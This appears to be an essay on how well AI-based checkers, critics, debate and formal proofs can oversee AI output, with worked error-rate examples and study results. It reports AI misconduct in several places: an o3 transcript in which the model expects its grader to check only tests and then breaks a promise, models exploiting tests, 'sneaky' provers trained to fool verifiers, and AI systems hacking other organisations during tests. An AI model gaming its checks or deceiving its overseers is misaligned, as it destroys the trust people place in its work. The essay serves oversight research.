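With a checker that accepts every correct answer, a model's pass rate is p + (1 − p)f, where p is the share of tasks it gets right and f is the false acceptance rate. If a model passes 60% of tasks and f is 10%, it is correct on about 56%. If further training then raises its pass rate to 80%, but it has learned to exploit the tests and f has risen to 60%, it is correct on only 50%. The pass rate has risen by 20 points while the understanding-execution gap has widened. On ImpossibleBench, where an honest agent fails by design, a higher pass rate is almost always a bad sign.

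A higher pass rate is therefore evidence of a smaller gap only if f has not risen too much. Checking this requires measuring success with tests that played no part in selecting, revising or training the model. Even a fresh test suite may be too lenient, whether or not the model cheats. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reviewed a small sample of code changes written by an AI agent. Those that passed all the human-written tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work, on average, before a project could use them.

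Training against a checker can also create the gap between understanding and execution that the checker is meant to close. In one transcript from the promise task, the late version of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that its grader would probably check only whether the tests passed, it made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as a clear example, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way. But the model had correctly stated what its developers wanted, and more feedback from the same grader would have rewarded it for doing something else.

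## Whether the division of labour carries over to AI oversight of AI output

A C compiler has a written language definition, and a tester can run the programs it produces. Much of what people now ask AI systems to produce, such as tax advice or a decision on a patient's referral, has neither advantage. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) uses the term "verification asymmetry" for the widening gap between what AI can do and what people can check. One response is to have AI do the checking too, with the same split between generator and checker that works for compilers.

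### Five premises

The case for this response depends on five premises, all of which hold for a task such as register allocation:

- Checking an output is easier than producing it.
- The specification exists apart from the output.
- The checker can show a failure as a concrete case, such as -7 and 2.
- The checker's errors differ from the generator's.
- The checker's error rates hold when the generator improves.

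A loop can work without some of these. CompCert's register check only accepts or rejects, so it needs no concrete cases, though a generator that has to repair its work usually needs them. A separate specification is harder to omit, because without one the checker can judge only whether an output looks good.

The table applies the premises to four kinds of output, from the most like compilation to the least.

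| Premise | Machine-checked proof | Code that a model reviews | Workflow compared with a written procedure | Research or policy advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking is easier | Yes | For showing a bug, not for ruling bugs out | For small parts | Often not |
| Separate specification | Yes, if a model didn't write the theorem | In part | Yes, but in ordinary prose | Rarely |
| Concrete failures | Yes | Yes, if someone runs the code | Yes, but a model simulates them | Only for facts and calculations |
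| Different errors | Yes | In part | In part | Doubtful |
| Stable error rates | Yes | No | Unknown | Nobody can measure them |

### Proofs, and who writes the theorem

A model may need thousands of attempts to find a proof, but a proof assistant's kernel only has to check each step. The model's misconceptions don't affect these checks, and the same rules apply to a stronger model's proofs. Any failure to carry this division of labour over to AI oversight would come from the theorem's statement, because the kernel can't check whether it expresses the intended claim.

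Classical program verification takes the specification as given. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, points out that language models often write both the reasoning and the specification it is checked against. In one system Yin surveyed, the Lean kernel checks a proof of each reasoning step, but a language model writes the statements to be proved. Yin therefore ranks verification methods by the source of the specification. A model's own declaration that it has checked its work ranks lowest. Rules derived from the text of the problem rank higher, and objective evidence, such as a measurement or the result of running a program, ranks higher still. Another model's answer doesn't count as objective evidence, because the two models' errors are likely to be correlated.

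Even objective evidence may show only that the proposed answers are right. Suppose a model is asked to solve x² = 9 and answers x = 3. Substituting 3 into the equation confirms that it is a solution but can't reveal that the model missed -3. A symbolic solver can, because it finds every solution.

Yin's verifier passed all 42 of its unit tests but still failed in use, in some cases because the model under test gave it the wrong subproblems to check. Adding the verification system did not improve accuracy in mathematics or code generation.

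Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply proof to the actions of an AI agent:

1. A language model turns a request in ordinary language into a policy function, which allows or blocks actions, and a set of formal constraints on that function.
2. A validator looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading.
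3. The system writes tests and revises the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the system uses the counterexample or error message to revise the function or the constraints.
5. When the agent is running, the function judges each action before the agent carries it out.

Two of these steps weaken the guarantee. In step 4, the loop can end because the system relaxed a constraint instead of correcting the function. In step 5, a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data. If a hospital's policy lets doctors but not nurses see a record, and the model mistakes a nurse for a doctor, the proved function will apply the rule for doctors and let the nurse see the record.

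### Models that review code

Whether reviewing code is easier than writing it depends on the verdict. A reviewer can show that a program is wrong with one input on which it fails, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the program. Showing that the program is right requires ruling out every such input, which can be harder than writing it. A reviewing model is therefore most trustworthy when it proposes a failing case and an interpreter runs the program to check it. If the model reports that it found no problems, the user can judge that report only by the model's past record.

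Researchers have trained critic models to find such problems. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. They also compared models' ability to recognise a poor answer with their ability to explain what was wrong with it. Even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, so a critic can have its own gap between understanding and execution.

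In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic on programs in which contractors had planted bugs, so the researchers knew which bugs it should find. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic's reviews to people's in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

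In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xie, Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the critic according to how much its feedback improved the generator's next version. Repeated critique and revision raised pass rates by up to 106.1% in relative terms, though some of this gain may come from the extra attempts. The critic also helped generators stronger than itself.

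The critic's feedback remained useful with stronger generators, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that its false acceptance rate stayed the same. Iyengar's analysis of HumanEval gives reason to doubt that it did, because a fixed set of tests missed a much larger share of wrong answers from stronger models. A model reviewer may likewise miss more mistakes as they get subtler, and may also miss errors it shares with the generator.

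### Splitting a judgement into smaller ones

Judging whether an agent's workflow follows a written procedure is less like compilation, because the procedure has no formal meaning. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTIC, a compiler that breaks this judgement into small pieces.

In their example, an agent routes a patient to one of two care programmes. The procedure assigns complex care to patients with a high risk score or a recent acute episode. The agent may misread "or" as "and", or wrongly rely on the doctor's referral message instead of the patient's recent hospital use.

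ARTIC turns the procedure into steps that pass named intermediate results, called artifacts. Each step declares which artifacts it reads and writes, and the program specifies which step comes next. The step that decides on complex care receives the risk score and the record of recent hospital use, but not the referral message. A separate analysis looks for steps with too many branches or too much material to track, and the compiler splits them.

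The compiler's own model can make mistakes while doing this, so ARTIC then checks the result in three ways.

Fixed rules check the procedure's structure. Suppose the procedure retrieves medical records only for high-risk patients, but a later step reads every patient's record. A rule that each artifact must exist before a step reads it, whichever path the procedure takes, will catch this error without a language model.

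**Local obligations** replace the question of whether the whole workflow is faithful. Write C ≤ N if every observable result of the compiled workflow C is one that the written procedure N allows. If C consists of two parts joined by an artifact, the rule is:

`C₁ ≤ N₁  and  C₂ ≤ N₂  and  N splits into N₁ then N₂   ⟹   (C₁; C₂) ≤ N`

A model checks each part separately and checks that the artifact between them contains what the rest of the procedure relies on. For a branch, it checks that the condition selects the same route in both versions and that each route is faithful. For a loop, it checks the condition and one pass through the body. Xu and colleagues prove that these local results together imply a result about the whole procedure.

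Dry runs look for concrete failures. The compiler lists the conditions in the procedure and invents cases in which changing one condition should change the outcome. Models then simulate the procedure and the compiled workflow separately, and the compiler compares the results. In one example, the compiled workflow checked that a referral message existed but not that its sender was entitled to make referrals. The two simulations gave different results for a case with an unqualified sender, and the compiler used that difference to locate the repair.

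This resembles translation validation, except that the proof is about the simulating model's interpretation of the procedure. If the model reads "or" as "and" in both simulations, the simulations agree, and every proof obligation can pass even though the workflow is wrong. Splitting up the judgement makes each part easier, but it does not catch a misreading shared by the compiler and the validator.

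It also changes the balance of errors. Suppose a workflow has ten obligations, and the validator wrongly rejects each one 5% of the time, independently. It will object to about 40% of faithful workflows (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But a flaw escapes only if the validator misses it in the part where it occurs. This trade-off is worthwhile if the compiler can try again, though a false objection may lead it to break something that was right.

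### How well artifact-driven compilation works

Xu and colleagues tested ARTIC on 488 cases from 11 fields, including customer service and the shipping of dangerous goods. The table shows the average share of cases that each of three models resolved. The "program" column gives the results when a coding agent turned the procedure into a program without ARTIC's analysis.

| Model carrying out the workflow | Original text | Program | ARTIC |
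|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62% | 73% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 73% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60% | 72% | 85% |

ARTIC beat the original text by an average of 28 percentage points, but it beat the ordinary program by only 9 to 13 points. The compiled workflow also checks artifacts as it runs and can retry a step, so not all of the gain comes from a better translation.

To measure the contribution of each component, the researchers removed some of them on the medical tasks, of which there were only 25:

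| Version | Cases resolved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 88% |
| No dry runs | 80% |
| No dry runs or local obligations | 72% |
| No dry runs or analysis of difficult steps | 48% |
| None of the three | 0% |
| Original text, not compiled | 48% |

Each case is worth four percentage points, so adding the dry runs resolved two more cases, and the two model-based checks together resolved four. Three compiler models scored from 76% to 84% on the same tasks, a spread as large as the effect of the dry runs. The evidence that reorganising difficult steps helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that checking the translation helps.

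Compiled workflows were also more consistent. Over ten repeated runs on the medical tasks, about 72% of cases succeeded every time, compared with 16% for the original text. But a workflow can be consistently wrong. On warehouse inspection, all three models resolved 50% of cases from the compiled version, although Qwen3-235B resolved 80% from the original text. The identical scores suggest that the validator had accepted a faulty workflow.

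Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores in this field and in checks on new business customers to steps that need judgement. The procedure for the business checks tells staff to "use their experience" to distinguish typing errors from invented company details. ARTIC can give that decision its own step with the right inputs, but a model still has to make the decision.

### Checking the inputs but not the reasoning

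Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, starts from requirements that are hard to state formally, such as that every relevant form must display a warning prominently. "Prominently" has no mathematical definition, but an agent asked for its opinion may still catch many failures.

Matsakis lets the agent decide whether the program meets a requirement, provided it leaves an evidence file with the inputs it used and its rationale. An automatic test then checks that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate, but no program checks the rationale. In Habeas Codicem, a small tool that Matsakis wrote partly as an experiment, developers can also label a function or test as relevant to a requirement, and the evidence must then include it.

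For the constant-folding function, the requirement might be that division follows C's rules. An agent could cite the function and the test on 7 and 2, and write that `//` discards the remainder just as C does. The citations are accurate, so the evidence passes the check, but the reasoning is wrong for -7 and 2. The check also does not show that the agent looked at all the relevant code, unless someone has labelled it.

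The file is still useful. If anyone edits the function, the recorded input no longer matches, so the automatic test fails and an agent has to reconsider the requirement. Later reviewers can also see exactly what the claim rests on. Anyone who knows that integer division in C rounds toward zero can quickly find the mistake about `//`, which is easier than auditing the whole compiler.

Matsakis calls this a correctness ratchet, because better agents can return to old rationales and find what earlier ones overlooked. Whether quality only improves depends on how often the later reviewer is right. Suppose 10 of 100 accepted claims are wrong, and a fresh reviewer challenges half of the wrong claims and 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer will raise 5 valid challenges and 4 or 5 mistaken ones. If the agent then acts on every challenge, it may damage nearly as much as it repairs. An independent test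 for each challenge would prevent most of this damage, but the requirements that need evidence files are often hard to test.

### Advice with no gold-standard tests

Suppose a government asks a model for a report on whether to raise its carbon tax. A checker can confirm that the cited studies exist, that the quotations are accurate and that the arithmetic is right. It is much harder to check whether the report left out an important effect on poorer households or gave too much weight to one forecast. If the government follows the advice, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

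The deeper difficulty is that estimating a checker's false acceptance rate requires a set of outputs known to be wrong. A larger test suite can identify these for code, but for advice of this kind, experts may disagree about which reports are wrong, so nobody knows where the precision ceiling is.

Debate is meant to give such questions parts that a judge can check. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument, because the opponent has an incentive to point it out. In an early demonstration with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

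Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about a story that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without it, while model judges reached 76% and 48%. A program marked whether each quotation the debaters used appeared in the story. This resembles Matsakis's check on inputs, because judges could trust the verified quotations but had to assess the arguments themselves.

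Much of this benefit depends on the debaters knowing something the judge doesn't. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that when only the debaters could read the source text, debate beat having the judge answer directly. Results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics and coding. Policy advice combines both situations, since a ministry lacks some facts and must also weigh the ones it has.

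Prover-verifier games train the generator, called the prover, to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a small verifier against two kinds of prover on school mathematics problems. The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. During training, the verifier became harder to fool. People judging solutions under a time limit became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The same training can therefore make correct solutions easier to check and wrong ones more convincing, so a user has to know which kind of prover wrote the answer.

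*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) modelled oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. It rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about 91% of games. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in debate but only 10.0% in a game about finding backdoors hidden in code. The games are simplified, but the results don't support the assumption that a fixed checker keeps working as the generator improves.

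A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that no opponent can find its flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem by having one system break a claim into smaller claims while the other estimates the probability that each is true. Under certain assumptions about how stable those estimates are, an honest system can win without doing far more computation than its opponent. The guarantee is theoretical, and like ARTIC's, it requires a question that can be broken into parts without losing what matters.

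The experiments with debate and prover-verifier games all used questions with known answers, because researchers needed those answers to score the results. The experiments show that these methods can help a judge who lacks a fact or can't follow a proof. Applying the methods to a dispute about how much weight to give poorer households is an extrapolation, since the parties may disagree about the standard for judging an answer.

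### The dispute over formal guarantees

Some researchers would prefer not to rely on a model's judgement at all. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification, given the world model. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* describes a British research programme that similarly aims for AI that people can trust in areas where a person must now oversee every step.

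Proponents expected better theorem proving to make this practical. One of them, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The commenter predicted that this would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. The forecast about proving was right. Taylor cites new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, with proofs that others could check, and Anthropic's 123 verified libraries show that the same ability extends to ordinary software. *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (Shafto, Ono and Kominers, 2026) calls for making mathematical verification a national mission.

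Critics reply that the main obstacle is describing the world and specifying what to prove, rather than the proving itself. The post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the proposals with the models that structural engineers use to estimate a bridge's tolerances. Dalrymple and colleagues want strong guarantees about a formal safety specification, which go much further than such estimates, and the post argues that descriptions of the physical world are too approximate to support them. Mike Dodds, a formal-methods practitioner, titled a 2025 article *Specifications Don't Exist*.

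People who favour formal methods often concede part of this. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* recommends using proofs to harden infrastructure, but stresses that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification fits the real world.

The two sides often discuss different properties. The WireGuard networking software sets up secure connections using a protocol that has a written specification. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project, funded by the research organisation RAND, to have AI help prove that about 1,200 lines of Linux code implement this protocol correctly and are memory-safe. There is no comparable specification for "the system does no serious harm", and proving things faster doesn't produce one.

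Recent incidents show that a single risk can involve both kinds of property. Taylor notes that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Someone could specify that a test environment sends data only to approved addresses, and a proof of this would rule out many such escapes if its model of the network was accurate. The proof would not show that the agent behaves well toward those addresses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a modest case for such proofs, arguing that securing only what people can define formally still leaves an agent with far fewer ways to exploit a system.

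Critics are right that no current method can state most of what people want from policy advice. Proving that the advising system can't send confidential data elsewhere doesn't require such a statement, but the danger is presenting that proof as assurance about the advice.

### What remains for people to do

Even if AI systems generate, check and repair the output, people still have to decide what counts as correct, and they have to do so repeatedly because using a system reveals requirements that nobody thought to state. Matsakis expects people to give high-level directions and let an agent fill in tedious formal details. The agents in Habeas Codicem have instructions to consult a person before changing a requirement. VeriGuard needs a similar rule for its constraints, since a system that can relax its own specification can always pass.

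People also have to audit outputs that the checker has accepted. Wrong outputs that pass attract less attention than rejected ones because they look like successes. If auditors examine n randomly chosen accepted outputs and find none wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate among accepted outputs is below 3/n, or 1% for a sample of 300. This result applies only to errors that the auditors can recognise and to the generator that produced the sample, so a new model requires a new audit.

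Random audits take a lot of work when the checker makes few mistakes. Auditors can also plant known faults, as McAleese and colleagues did to train their critic, and count how many the checker accepts. This estimates the false acceptance rate directly, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. An auditor could change one "or" to "and" in a compiled ARTIC workflow, or alter a figure or remove a section on poorer households in the carbon tax report. But the checker's performance on these faults is weak evidence of whether it would notice an effect that neither the model nor the auditor has thought of.
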